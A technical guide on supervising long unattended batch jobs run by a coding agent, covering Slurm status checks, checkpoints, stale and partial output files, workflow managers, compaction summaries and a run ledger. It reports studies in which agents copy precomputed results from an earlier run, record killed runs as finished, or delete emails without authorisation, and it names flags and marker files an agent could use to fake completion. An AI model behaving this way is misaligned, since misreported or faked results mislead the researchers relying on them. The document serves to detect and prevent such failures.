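The sensor group can put the whole job in one file, `job.sh`. The cluster's usual resource requests would go below the first line.

```bash
#!/bin/bash
set -euo pipefail
out=runs/cal-07
mkdir -p "$out"
rm -f "$out/COMPLETE"
python -u recalibrate.py --out "$out" 2>&1 | tee -a "$out/run.log"
python count_results.py "$out" --expect 1200
date > "$out/COMPLETE"
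```

The second line makes the shell stop at the first failed command, including a failure inside a pipe. Python's output goes to the screen and to a log. A short program that the group writes in advance then checks that the results and the listed failures add up to 1,200. The job creates the file `COMPLETE` only after this check passes, so the file won't exist if a signal kills Python or the shell before then. An agent could create the file by hand, so a hook (a script that the harness runs automatically) should repeat the count before anyone relies on the file.

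The agent submits the job and saves its number:

```bash
sbatch --parsable job.sh > jobid.txt
```

Saving the number to a file is necessary because Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, and variables set in one command are gone in the next. To find out how the job is doing, the agent queries Slurm's accounting records:

```bash
sacct -j "$(cat jobid.txt)" --format=JobID,State,ExitCode,Elapsed
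```

An agent that checks only `ExitCode` may report success for a job that ran out of time, because such a job can show `0:0` there even when its `State` is `TIMEOUT`. The agent should read the `State` column and call the job finished only when the state is `COMPLETED` and the file `COMPLETE` exists. Otherwise, it should describe the job as "waiting", "running" or "failed".

For a ten-hour job, one check every half hour is enough. Each check should be a short command that returns immediately, because a command that starts with `sleep` and waits for the job will hit Claude Code's time limit. Claude Code has a Monitor tool that runs a small script in the background and passes each line of its output to the model, so the agent can react when the job's state changes. In an unattended run, a Monitor watch ends after five minutes by default, so the tool is a poor choice for an overnight job.

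### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a job can continue. The sensor script makes one each time it writes a batch, and at 30 seconds per file, a killed job can lose up to 50 minutes of work. Saving more often reduces the loss but takes time. A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2*CM*), where *C* is the time one save takes and *M* is the average time between interruptions. If a save takes two seconds and interruptions occur every eight hours on average, the interval is √(2 × 2 × 28,800) ≈ 339 seconds, or about 11 files.

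A process killed during a save can also leave half a file under a valid name. To prevent this, the script should write each result under a temporary name and rename the file once it is complete. A simulation has to save more than a batch job, because its checkpoint needs the current step, all the variables that the next step depends on, and the state of the random number generator. Without the generator's state, the restarted simulation will follow a different random sequence from the uninterrupted one.

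A restart can duplicate work if the original process is still alive. On a single machine, `flock -n job.lock bash job.sh` exits without running the job if another copy holds the lock. The lock lasts until the job's processes end. Slurm's option `--dependency=singleton` makes a job wait until the same user's earlier jobs with the same name have ended.

Retrying a job can also corrupt the results by repeating steps that add data. Writing `file_801.csv` twice leaves one file, but appending a row to a shared table twice leaves two rows, and averages computed from that table will usually be wrong. CLI Agent Spec warns about these duplicates when an agent retries after a timeout. The simplest way to avoid them is to save one result per input and build any shared table at the end.

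The interrupted trial run can test this too. If the restart works, its results will be identical to those of the uninterrupted trial.

### The job killed at line 840

Suppose the sensor group had run its 1,200 files through this job file, still saving in batches of 100. After seven hours, the log stops at line 840. Slurm reports the state as `OUT_OF_MEMORY`, and there is no `COMPLETE` file. The group knows that the job failed, and why, without interpreting the log.

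Going by the log, the agent would restart at file 841, but the folder `runs/cal-07` contains only the 800 results saved in complete batches. The agent should list the inputs that have neither a result from this run nor a recorded error, and process those. There are 400 of them, starting at file 801, and they will take about three hours and 20 minutes. The total of ten hours and 20 minutes is within the group's budget of 14 hours, and only 20 minutes of work was lost.

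If the agent restarted at 841 instead, the folder would contain 1,160 results, and the counting program would stop the job before it created `COMPLETE`. Both this count and a restart based on which files exist are reliable only if the folder started empty or the programs check each result's run identifier.

Before restarting, the agent should also find out why the memory ran out. If the script keeps every result in memory after saving it, a run over the remaining 400 files will probably finish because it needs less than half as much memory, but the same script would fail again on the next large archive. If the agent changes the script in a way that could affect the values, it should rerun all 1,200 files under a new identifier.

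Until the restart finishes, the agent could report: "Run cal-07 ended after seven hours because it ran out of memory. It saved 800 results, and 400 files still need processing."

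## Checking the output files: missing, partial and stale results

Even when Slurm lists the sensor job as `COMPLETED` and the agent reports success, the group still doesn't know what is in the output folder. The quickest check is to count the files and print the first lines of a few, but this can miss a half-written result or one from last week.

### Half-written and empty files

Some file formats make truncation obvious. A JSON file that stops early lacks its closing bracket, so parsing it fails. A gzip file ends with a checksum, and `gzip -t` fails if the end is missing. A CSV file has no end marker. If a result should hold 1,440 readings and the process dies after writing 900, those 900 rows still form a valid table. If the cut falls inside a number, 21.347 may become 21.3, which is still a plausible temperature. An agent that runs `head` sees only the column names and the first few rows,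 which are correct, so it can miss the truncation.

Empty files often come from the shell. In this command, the shell creates `out.csv` before it starts Python:

```bash
python calibrate_one.py in.csv > out.csv
```

If Python then fails, an empty file remains, and a count of the output files includes it. *DELETE_ON_ERROR ?* (Kasal, 2005) describes a build in which a generator program failed and left an empty file behind. The command `find results -size 0` lists such files, but it misses a file that contains only column names.

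### Old results that look current

Many scripts skip any input that already has a result, so that a restart doesn't repeat finished work:

```python
if output.exists():
    continue
```

If the folder still holds yesterday's results when the calibration changes, this test skips all 1,200 files. The script returns zero, and the agent finds 1,200 results. The main clue is that the script ends within seconds, when the job should take ten hours.

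Some pipelines look for a marker file instead. According to cellranger-snakemake's *FAQ*, each step writes an empty file ending in `.done` when it succeeds, and later runs skip any step whose marker exists. The marker is separate from the results, so it can remain after someone deletes or replaces them. The `COMPLETE` file in the previous section has the same weakness, so the job file deletes it at the start of each run.

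A cache stores each result under a key and returns it whenever that key comes up again, so the key has to include everything that affects the result. If the sensor script stores calibrated values under the raw file's name alone, it will keep returning the old values after the calibration table changes and will write them to new files with today's date.

The right cache key depends on the experiment. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark on outdated information in agents' memory, caches each model answer under a key made up of the model, prompt and maximum length. This works because the models always choose the most likely next token. In a project that varied the randomness of the answers, the same key could return an answer generated at the wrong setting. The cache also holds judgments from abandoned runs. The researchers disclose this and report none of those judgments, but a script that averaged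 everything in the cache would include them.

Old logs can mislead an agent in a similar way. The job file in the previous section appends to its log with `tee -a`, so if someone reuses the folder for a second run, a search for "file 1200 done" will find the line from the first run even if the second has crashed. Giving each run its own log, named after the Slurm job number, avoids this.

A notebook, which mixes text with blocks of code called cells, keeps variables in memory until someone restarts it. If an agent corrects the cell that loads the calibration table but reruns only the cell that draws the plot, the plot appears without an error but still uses the old table. The command `jupyter nbconvert --to notebook --execute analysis.ipynb` starts with empty memory, runs every cell in order and stops at the first error. The results will still be stale if the notebook loads an old file from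 disk.

### Reported cases

The published evidence that agents treat old output files as current is limited to a few cases. The clearest comes from *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks. Claude Code could not generate the data it needed, so it searched the file system, found a folder from an earlier run and copied about 6 MB of precomputed results into its workspace. The researchers call this "unambiguous cheating" and recommend isolating each run's workspace. The agent had written that it would try the folder "from the previous run", so the session record showed where the files came from. The file dates probably would not have shown this, because an ordinary copy gets a new date.

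In another ResearchGym task, Claude Code reported accuracies of 79.0% and 79.26% for one method, although the two figures required incompatible settings.

*Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that trained on stale data because it could not tell which version of a result file was current. Its results were scattered across several servers without a central index. Even after people had organised the files, its paper-writing stage fetched the wrong ones until someone specified exact paths.

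Partial results can cause the same confusion. In *AlphaLab* (2026), another automated research system, some traffic-forecasting scores came from a quick trial on 10 instances instead of the full evaluation on 6,034, but they appeared on the same leaderboard as scores from full evaluations.

Outdated instructions are a related problem. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction files contained an outdated test command. The command found no tests and returned an error code, but the agents piped the output into `tail` or `head`, which hid the code. In 19 of the 40 Claude Sonnet runs with an outdated file, the agent's first check of its bug fix ran no tests. The outdated files did not affect whether the agents fixed the bugs, so grading the final code would not have revealed the empty checks.

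An agent can notice a conflict and still not act on it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the instruction file contradicted the existing code, and 649 of the agents' 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file in 86.4% of its choices. An instruction file usually reflects what the user wants, so an agent has some reason to obey it. That reason doesn't apply to an old result, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents accept stale outputs.

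None of these works measured how often agents use stale results. The evidence is much thinner than for overstated completion, which Yang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues counted across hundreds of reports and runs. Stale results may also be harder to count, because they rarely cause an error and the records may not show which version an agent used. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time.

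### Finding the 400 stale files

In the sensor group's original folder, 800 results came from today's run and 400 from yesterday's. If the script writes a run identifier on the first line of every result, a second search exposes what the count misses:

```bash
ls results/*.csv | wc -l                         # 1200
grep -l "^# run=cal-07 " results/*.csv | wc -l   # 800
grep -L "^# run=cal-07 " results/*.csv           # names the other 400
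```

The first command finds all 1,200 files, so a check based on the count passes. The third lists exactly which files the agent needs to process again.

File dates would also separate the two groups here, but they are less reliable because copying and other routine operations can change them. For example, Git gives the files it updates the date of the checkout, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Snakemake, a workflow program.

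The script has to write the identifier at the same time as the data. If an agent adds it to every file in the folder afterwards, the 400 old results will get it too. The job file should therefore set the identifier and pass it to the script.

### What a spot check can find

Suppose the files have no identifiers and a person has to inspect a random sample. If a share *p* of the files is stale, the chance that *n* independent draws miss every stale file is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for the trial files. With ten draws, that chance is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, if one third of the files are stale, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if 1% are stale.

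If a share *p* of the files is stale, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one stale file is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. When *p* is small, this is about 3/*p*.

| Stale share | Chance that ten draws find none | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.7% | 8 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Independent draws can select the same file twice. Sampling without repeats takes slightly fewer draws, which is why the earlier calculation for the trial gave 264 instead of 299.

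Ten clean files are weak evidence that the rest are clean. If about 310 of the 1,200 files (26%) were stale, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. An agent that inspects the first ten files in the sensor folder will find ten current results every time, because all the stale ones come after file 800. A command such as `shuf -n 10` selects ten files at random from a list.

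A program can read the identifiers in all 1,200 files within seconds, so that check does not need sampling. Sampling is more useful for checks that need a person, such as comparing a plotted result with the raw readings.

### Remedies and what they miss

| Remedy | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An empty folder for each run | Old outputs left among new ones | Old data that the script loads from elsewhere, or that the agent copies in |
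| A temporary name until the file is complete | Half-written results | A complete file with the wrong contents |
| A manifest | Missing and unexpected files | Any fault that the listed properties don't cover |
| Reconciled counts | Inputs or rows that disappeared | Wrong values in the right number of rows |
| Checksums | Changes made after the checksum was saved | Files that were already stale or wrong |
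| Hashes of code and inputs | Results from an older script or calibration table | Anything left out of the hash, such as a library version |

The temporary name, recommended earlier for checkpoints, takes two extra lines of code:

```python
temporary = output.with_suffix(".tmp")
save(result, temporary)
os.replace(temporary, output)
```

Saving under a temporary name and then renaming the file works best in an empty folder. If an older result already has the final name, it stays there after a crash during `save`, so the group gets a stale file instead of a partial one. The temporary and final files should also be on the same disk, because the shell command `mv` moves files between disks by copying them, and an interruption can leave a partial copy.

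Reconciling the counts means accounting for every input. For example, 1,191 saved results, seven unreadable files and two deliberate exclusions add up to 1,200. The check should compare names as well as totals, because the total will still match if one file is missing and another appears twice. Each failure or exclusion needs a reason and counts towards the limit of 12. Otherwise, an agent could balance the total by labelling every missing file "excluded".

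The rows in each file need the same check. A script that matches readings to the calibration table by sensor number may silently drop every reading whose number isn't in the table. The check is simplest if the script marks bad readings instead of deleting them, because each result should then have exactly as many rows as its input. A row count would also expose AlphaLab's problem, since 10 instances are easy to tell from 6,034.

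A checksum such as a SHA-256 hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) comes with a manifest that records a SHA-256 hash for every source file, result and agent session, and a command that recomputes the hashes. This shows whether the files have changed since the hashes were recorded, but it doesn't detect a file that was already stale at that point. An agent that edits a result can also regenerate the manifest, so the group should keep a copy of the manifest where the agent can't change it.

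Comparing checksums between runs can reveal a cache fault that run identifiers don't reveal. After a calibration change, most results should differ from yesterday's. If the data rows in today's files have the same hashes as yesterday's, the script probably used the old calibration table. The hashes have to exclude the first line, because it contains the run identifier, which changes with each run. The group needs yesterday's files for this comparison, which is another reason to give each run its own folder.

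Hashing small files is quick, but the time grows with the size of the archive. At 500 MB per second, hashing 10 TB takes about five and a half hours.

A hash of the calibration table is useful only if the script computes it from the data it loads. If a wrapper hashes the new table on disk while the script reads an old copy from a cache, every result will have the wrong label. Recording the Git version of the code can also mislabel results, because an uncommitted edit doesn't change the version. Hashing the script file avoids this. Jarmak applies the same principle to the checks, tying each verdict to the version of the files, the version of the checking program and the environment of the run.

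### A program that checks every file

The sensor group can replace the simple counting program in its job file with this one:

```python
import sys
from pathlib import Path

out, label = Path(sys.argv[1]), sys.argv[2]
rows = {}
for line in Path("manifest.txt").read_text().splitlines():
    name, number = line.split()
    rows[name] = int(number)

expected = set(rows)
results = {p.name for p in out.glob("*.csv")}
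failures = (out / "failed.txt").read_text().splitlines()
failed = {line.split()[0] for line in failures}

problems = [f"missing: {n}" for n in expected - results - failed]
problems += [f"unexpected: {n}" for n in (results | failed) - expected]
problems += [f"saved and failed: {n}" for n in results & failed]
for name in results & expected:
    text = (out / name).read_text().splitlines()
    if not text or text[0] != label:
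        problems.append(f"wrong origin: {name}")
    elif len(text) - 2 != rows[name]:
        problems.append(f"wrong length: {name}")
if len(failed) > 12:
    problems.append(f"too many failures: {len(failed)}")

print("\n".join(problems) or "all files accounted for")
sys.exit(1 if problems else 0)
```

Before the run, the group writes `manifest.txt`, which lists each file's name and number of readings. The recalibration script creates `failed.txt`, which lists each failed or excluded file with its reason. The label is the full first line that every result should have, such as `# run=cal-07 table=3f9a61c2`, where `3f9a61c2` is the beginning of the table's hash. The program subtracts two from the number of lines to allow for the label and the column names.

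In the original folder, this program would print 400 lines beginning "wrong origin" and return 1. It doesn't test the calibrated values, so a reversed offset would pass.

### How Make, Snakemake and Nextflow reuse results

Workflow managers run a chain of steps and skip those that are already up to date. They can replace much of the hand-written checking, but their rules differ. The table shows their default behaviour, except that Nextflow's `-resume` option is switched on.

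| Event | Make | Snakemake | Nextflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command in a step changes | Keeps the old result | Runs the step again | Runs the step again |
| A step fails halfway through a file | Keeps the file and later treats it as current | Deletes the file | Runs the step again in a new folder |
| A step returns zero but writes an empty file | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Make compares file dates and skips a step if its result is newer than all the inputs listed for it. The calibration table and the script therefore have to be listed as inputs, or changing them won't make the step run again.

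A failed step is more dangerous. GNU's *Errors in Recipes* explains that a command can fail after changing its output file, leaving a corrupt file whose date makes it look current. The next run then skips that step. If the makefile contains the line `.DELETE_ON_ERROR:`, Make deletes the file when the command fails. GNU says users almost always want this, but Make leaves it off by default for compatibility with older versions.

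Make normally deletes the unfinished output if someone interrupts it with Ctrl-C, but it can't do this when SIGKILL ends Make itself. GNU's *Interrupting or Killing make* therefore recommends the temporary-name method described above.

Snakemake, which is popular in bioinformatics, also checks for changes to a step's code, parameters, set of inputs and software environment. For inputs smaller than 1 MB, it compares checksums, so a new date alone doesn't trigger another run. The step's code may be only a command such as `python recalibrate.py`, so it is safest to list the script as an input too.

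Snakemake deletes a step's old outputs before running the step, according to Snakemake's *Snakefiles and Rules*. A script that skips work when its output files exist therefore won't leave stale results, provided the workflow declares those files as outputs. Snakemake accepts empty outputs unless the workflow marks them with `ensure(..., non_empty=True)`. New files can take a moment to appear on slow shared storage, so Snakemake waits up to five seconds before treating a file as missing.

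If Snakemake itself stops unexpectedly during a step, it can detect the unfinished files the next time it starts. It then exits with an error that suggests the option `--rerun-incomplete`. In *Snakemake throwing IncompleteFilesException when using --forceall?*, a user named Jon reports getting this error even after requesting a complete rebuild.

An agent can get past the error in several bad ways. According to Snakemake's *Command line interface*, `--ignore-incomplete` turns the check off and `--cleanup-metadata` removes the marks that identify unfinished files. `--touch` gives existing files a new date without running anything, which the manual describes as a way to "pretend that the rules were executed". The sensor group should forbid all three in its instructions and search the session record for them. `--list-untracked` is more helpful because it lists leftover files that the workflow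 doesn't use.

Nextflow gives each task its own folder, so files from a failed attempt can't mix with those from a later one. As Floden explains on the website of Seqera, the company behind Nextflow, the program computes a 128-bit identifier from the task's inputs, command, software environment and any scripts the task uses from the project's `bin` folder. With `-resume`, Nextflow reuses a task's results only if the identifier matches, the expected outputs exist and the task ended with a valid exit code.

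By default, Nextflow includes each input file's path, date and size in the identifier, rather than its full contents, according to Seqera's *Caching and resuming*. For shared file systems that report inconsistent dates, Seqera recommends a "lenient" mode that ignores the date. If an offset in the calibration table changes from 0.41 to 0.47, the file's path and size stay the same, so in this mode Nextflow would reuse all 1,200 old results. Giving each version of the table a new file name prevents this.

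## Resuming the work: how session summaries record unfinished runs as results

On a job that lasts several days, the agent usually continues from a compaction summary, and a new session the next morning may start from it too. If the summary lists the recalibration as finished, the agent has little reason to open the output folder and may never run the file checks.

### Killed commands in Claude Code's summaries

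*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) documents this failure in Claude Code. Several commands timed out and ended with exit code 143, the usual sign of a SIGTERM. The compaction summaries recorded the commands' partial output as confirmed results. In later sessions, Claude Code accepted these summaries without checking them, even when it was running a different version of the model.

Tamba attributes the failure to confusing observed output, the text that appears in the terminal while a command runs, with persisted output, which is saved to durable storage. A killed command can print plenty of text to the terminal without saving anything to disk.

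Vaughan's article, also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, gives more detail about Tamba's evidence, which consists of four instances from one 48-hour workflow. In Vaughan's example, the record read "iterations A1 and A2 completed successfully", but the output file contained no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors, which a web server returns when it rejects a request as invalid. A session using Claude Opus 4.6 inherited a false confirmation from an earlier session that had used Opus 4.7.

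The output file in this example existed and wasn't empty, so it would have passed a check of its name and size, and someone had to read the entries to find the problem. The eleven errors also suggest that the kill was only part of the problem, since a longer time limit would not have made the server accept invalid requests.

Vaughan points out that the model recorded lines it had received from the terminal and did not invent anything, although the paper's subtitle refers to tools that "fabricate" results. Changing to another model therefore gives little protection. The new model receives the same summary, which may contain neither the exit code nor the contents of the file.

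Tamba gives no failure rate, so the four false entries could be out of 20 killed commands, which would be a serious fault, or out of 2,000, which would be a rare one. All four come from a single workflow and may share a cause that other projects don't have. They do show that the failure happens and can pass from one session to the next.

An exit code is easy to lose because it appears once, among thousands of lines, and usually isn't in any file. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested a similar case, in which an agent read ten made-up operational facts, such as a rollback deadline, from a file that disappeared right afterwards. In the runs without an added memory system, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the ten facts. A model may be more likely to keep a notice about its main job than an invented deadline, but the result is a good reason to save exit codes to disk.

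### Summary entries without a source

Most compaction prompts ask for more than a record of events. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. The model writing the summary therefore has to judge how far the work has got. The summary mixes these judgements with facts from the terminal, and the agent can't tell them apart when it resumes the work.

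Min and Chen examined the summaries that OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, produced during 90 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each run three times. An automated judge looked for a source for each of 26,881 summary entries in the outputs the agent had received or in the previous summary. It found no source for 17.9% of the entries, which is an upper bound because the judge tends to reject doubtful entries. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open to-do items.

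They then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific summary entry. No recorded output supported 22 of those entries, and three more contradicted an output. The most common fault, found in 15 runs, was that the summary changed the meaning of a user's instruction. In some of a group of six runs, the summary presented a partial result as complete, which is the fault closest to Tamba's cases.

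Bad summaries may have caused fewer than 83% of the failures, because any agent that continues from a summary has to act on something in it, and successful runs presumably did so too. In one task, all three runs carried the same unsupported entry, and one still succeeded. The 35 runs also came from only ten scenarios, and language models did the annotation.

Removing the unsupported entries gives better evidence that they do harm. In Min and Chen's source-judged compaction, the judge scores each new entry on whether it has a source, and a program deletes those with low scores before the agent continues. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the simulated apps, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. In the other three combinations of model and benchmark, it rose by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task.

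However, this filter would probably keep the false confirmations that Tamba describes, because the entry "840 files are done" has a source if the terminal showed "file 840 done". Min and Chen acknowledge that they filter entries by origin and not by correctness. In their data, supported entries were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% compared with 90.6%). To catch an unfinished run, the judge would have to check entries against the output files instead of the terminal text.

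When the model that wrote the summaries judged its own entries, results were worse than with no filter in three of the four combinations. In a repeat test, it changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for the specialised judge. Turning off the randomness in a model's answers may not prevent this, since *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that grades could still vary when it tested this on safety-evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. A program that counts the rows in a file gives the same count each time it runs on that file.

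### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, use the agent's own later behaviour to check the summary. In ordinary compaction this is impossible, because the agent stops while the model writes the summary and then has nothing else to work from. If the summary contains a mistake, the agent's next steps will be consistent with the mistake. Slipstream changes the order:

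1. When the history reaches a set length, the model starts writing a summary, but the agent carries on working from the full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judge compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent relied on, and whether it would lead to the same plan.
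4. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, it replaces the old history, and the agent keeps the recent steps alongside it. Otherwise, the system first repairs the missing or distorted entry.

Success rates improved by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points across all twelve combinations of model, task and compaction threshold. In one of the two best cases, the small model Qwen3.5-9B went from solving 22.0% of a set of software bugs to 30.8%. Tasks also took 11.3% to 39.7% less time because the agent no longer waited for summaries. A version that overlapped the work without using the judge was about as fast as the full version but no more accurate than ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check.

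The experiments used two fairly small models and compacted the context after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A current model with a million-token context window compacts far less often, so it may gain less.

Whether Slipstream would catch a killed run depends on what the agent does in the next few steps. If the agent has noticed the kill and starts listing the missing files while the summary records the run as finished, the judge should detect the conflict. But if the agent has misread the terminal too, its next steps will agree with the false summary. The agent might also work on something else for hours before it needs the results, and an error that first appears after the check is over goes uncorrected. In the coding tasks, about 12% of summary errors first affected the agent's behaviour after the third step.

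### Losing the instruction to verify

The sensor group can tell the agent to check the output files before it reports a run as finished. But that instruction is also part of the history, so compaction can remove it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They dropped 6.2% of those about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A request to check the files before reporting is an instruction about how to work, and "do not edit the raw data" is one about what to leave alone.

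The losses grow over a long job. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the task began with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

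Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*, with only 17% of instructions surviving on average. They mostly tested smaller models and usually inserted a single instruction at the start of a long, unrelated history. The 81% from real sessions is probably a better guide to a laboratory's work with a current agent.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens after an instruction disappears. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the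 number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Such instructions are safer stored outside the conversation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a separate program that extracted the user's constraints and attached them to each summary preserved more than 90% of the constraints. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a simpler mechanism in Claude Code, which reloads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder from disk after every compaction. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain paths, are summarized with everything else and reloaded only when Claude Code next accesses a matching file. The rule about checking outputs therefore belongs in the main file.

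Vaughan also recommends compacting earlier, so that each summary has less material to cover. The evidence for this is mixed. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, about 90% of instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the history grew. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and Salle and colleagues found that rules disappear as summaries accumulate. For a job of several days, keeping the rules on disk is much better than relying on earlier compaction.

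### How much harm compaction does overall

Compaction doesn't ruin most long jobs, and in the broadest test it had little effect on scores. Salle and colleagues built five compaction methods into OpenCode, an open-source harness, and tested four models on three benchmarks: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch, and training small language models. No method consistently beat plain self-summary, in which the model summarises its own work and continues.

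One of the alternatives saved the full history to disk so the agent could look up anything the summary left out. This did not raise scores, and it seemed to make GPT-5.3-Codex worse at replicating papers. Starting compaction at 160,000 rather than 380,000 tokens made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 did as well in runs with 16 or more compactions as in runs with few. The experiment had only two runs per task and setting, and a handful of tasks in each benchmark, so it could have missed moderate differences, but it would probably have shown a large general loss.

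Compaction can help with data analysis. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 percentage points with compaction on DataClaw, a benchmark for data agents. Agents that tended to answer too early also became more likely to submit the right value once it had appeared in a tool's output. The summary kept an observed value available, which helps when the value is right but spreads a false confirmation when it is wrong. But runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls to the model, and some weaker agents got stuck in repetitive loops more often.

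Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a more pessimistic result in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, replaced the history partway through with a summary about a tenth as long, and let the agent continue. On average, it then solved 56.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best summaries of the twelve models, and the agent solved 68.5% with them. The test is strict because the agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed. An agent that spent a few actions rechecking earlier results could run out before it finished, whereas a laboratory can allow extra time for rechecking.

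The CompAct-Bench results also show why it helps to save work in files. The agent solved 64.0% of coding tasks after an early compaction and 86.1% after a late one, when more of the finished work was on disk. In web research, where the evidence was mostly in the history, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. Some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent was then more likely to stop too soon.

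Salle and colleagues explain their own results similarly. They call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed and the agent's progress is on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out by reading its own files. The agent can do the same in the sensor job if it opens the folder.

### Whether these benchmarks would reveal a false confirmation

A good benchmark score after compaction shows that the agent's final work was good, but some claims in its summaries may still have been false. The three benchmarks Salle and colleagues used are poorly suited to finding the failure Tamba describes.

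For the paper replications, Salle and colleagues used a version of the benchmark that grades the code without running it, so an agent could record a killed experiment as finished and lose no points. For the rebuilt programs, the tests examine only the final version, so a false claim about an earlier run affects the score only if it leads to a fault that the agent never repairs. Model training is the closest match to delegated science, since a training run can take hours and crash before it saves anything. But scores on that benchmark varied too much for Salle and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

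Their accuracy comparisons also include only runs that ended with a valid submission. If an agent mistakenly treated a trained model as saved, its run could drop out of the average instead of lowering it.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could kill commands at known points, force a compaction, and count how often the summary records the run as finished and how often the resumed agent opens the output file. None of these studies did this, so good benchmark scores are weak evidence against Tamba's finding, although they suggest that agents often recover when the files are available. A failure after compaction isn't necessarily caused by it either, since, as Jarmak points out, the task can fail for an unrelated reason.

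### A ledger of runs and checks

The agent needs a record that compaction can't rewrite. Vaughan describes two systems that keep one. The one in *Addressable Recall Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) stores every command with its return code and a hash, and never overwrites an entry. The other, which Vaughan (2026) attributes to Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce, builds a running ledger from the agent's event stream.

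The sensor group can manage with a text file and a short script, `record.sh`:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# usage: record.sh RUN OUTPUT COMMAND...
run=$1; out=$2; shift 2
cmd="$*"
note() {
  printf '%s\t%s\t%s\t%s\t%s\n' \
    "$(date -Is)" "$run" "$1" "$out" "$cmd" >> ledger.tsv
}
note started
"$@"
code=$?
note "exit=$code"
exit "$code"
```

The script adds one line to `ledger.tsv` before a command starts and another when it ends. Each line contains the time, the run identifier, the exit code if there is one, the output path and the command. If the script itself is killed, the second line will be missing, so a "started" line on its own means that the run is still going or stopped without a record.

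The group uses the same script for the calculation and for the program that checks every file, here called `check_files.py`:

```bash
sbatch --parsable record.sh cal-07 runs/cal-07 bash job.sh > jobid.txt
bash record.sh cal-07 runs/cal-07 \
  python check_files.py runs/cal-07 "# run=cal-07 table=3f9a61c2"
```

The group runs the second command after the job ends. The cluster's resource requests now go at the top of `record.sh`, because Slurm reads them from the submitted script.

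In its notes, the agent marks each claim as "verified" or "unverified". A claim is verified only if the ledger contains a check of the files it describes that returned zero after the last run that wrote to them. If anyone later changes the files, the script or the calibration table, the claim becomes unverified. "Verified" covers only what the check tests, in this case that the files are present, complete and from the right run.

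When a session resumes, the agent follows these steps:

1. Read `ledger.tsv` before acting on anything in the summary.
2. If a run has no exit code, ask Slurm whether it is still running, because compaction doesn't stop jobs.
3. Treat every result in the summary as unverified until the ledger shows otherwise.
4. Before using an inherited result, run the check again and read the value from the file. Do not copy numbers from the summary.
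5. If the summary and the files disagree, correct the notes and report the difference.

These steps go in the main CLAUDE.md file, because the ledger doesn't help an agent that has lost the instruction to read it. If the archive is too large to recheck at every restart, the agent can check only the files that the next step will use.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect, because none of the studies above tested whether a ledger reduces false confirmations. Saving the full history to disk did not improve benchmark scores, but that history was a long file, and the agent had to decide when to open it. The ledger has only two lines per command, and the agent reads it at the start. The ledger misses any command that the agent runs without `record.sh`, and the agent could edit the file, so the group should compare it with Slurm's records.

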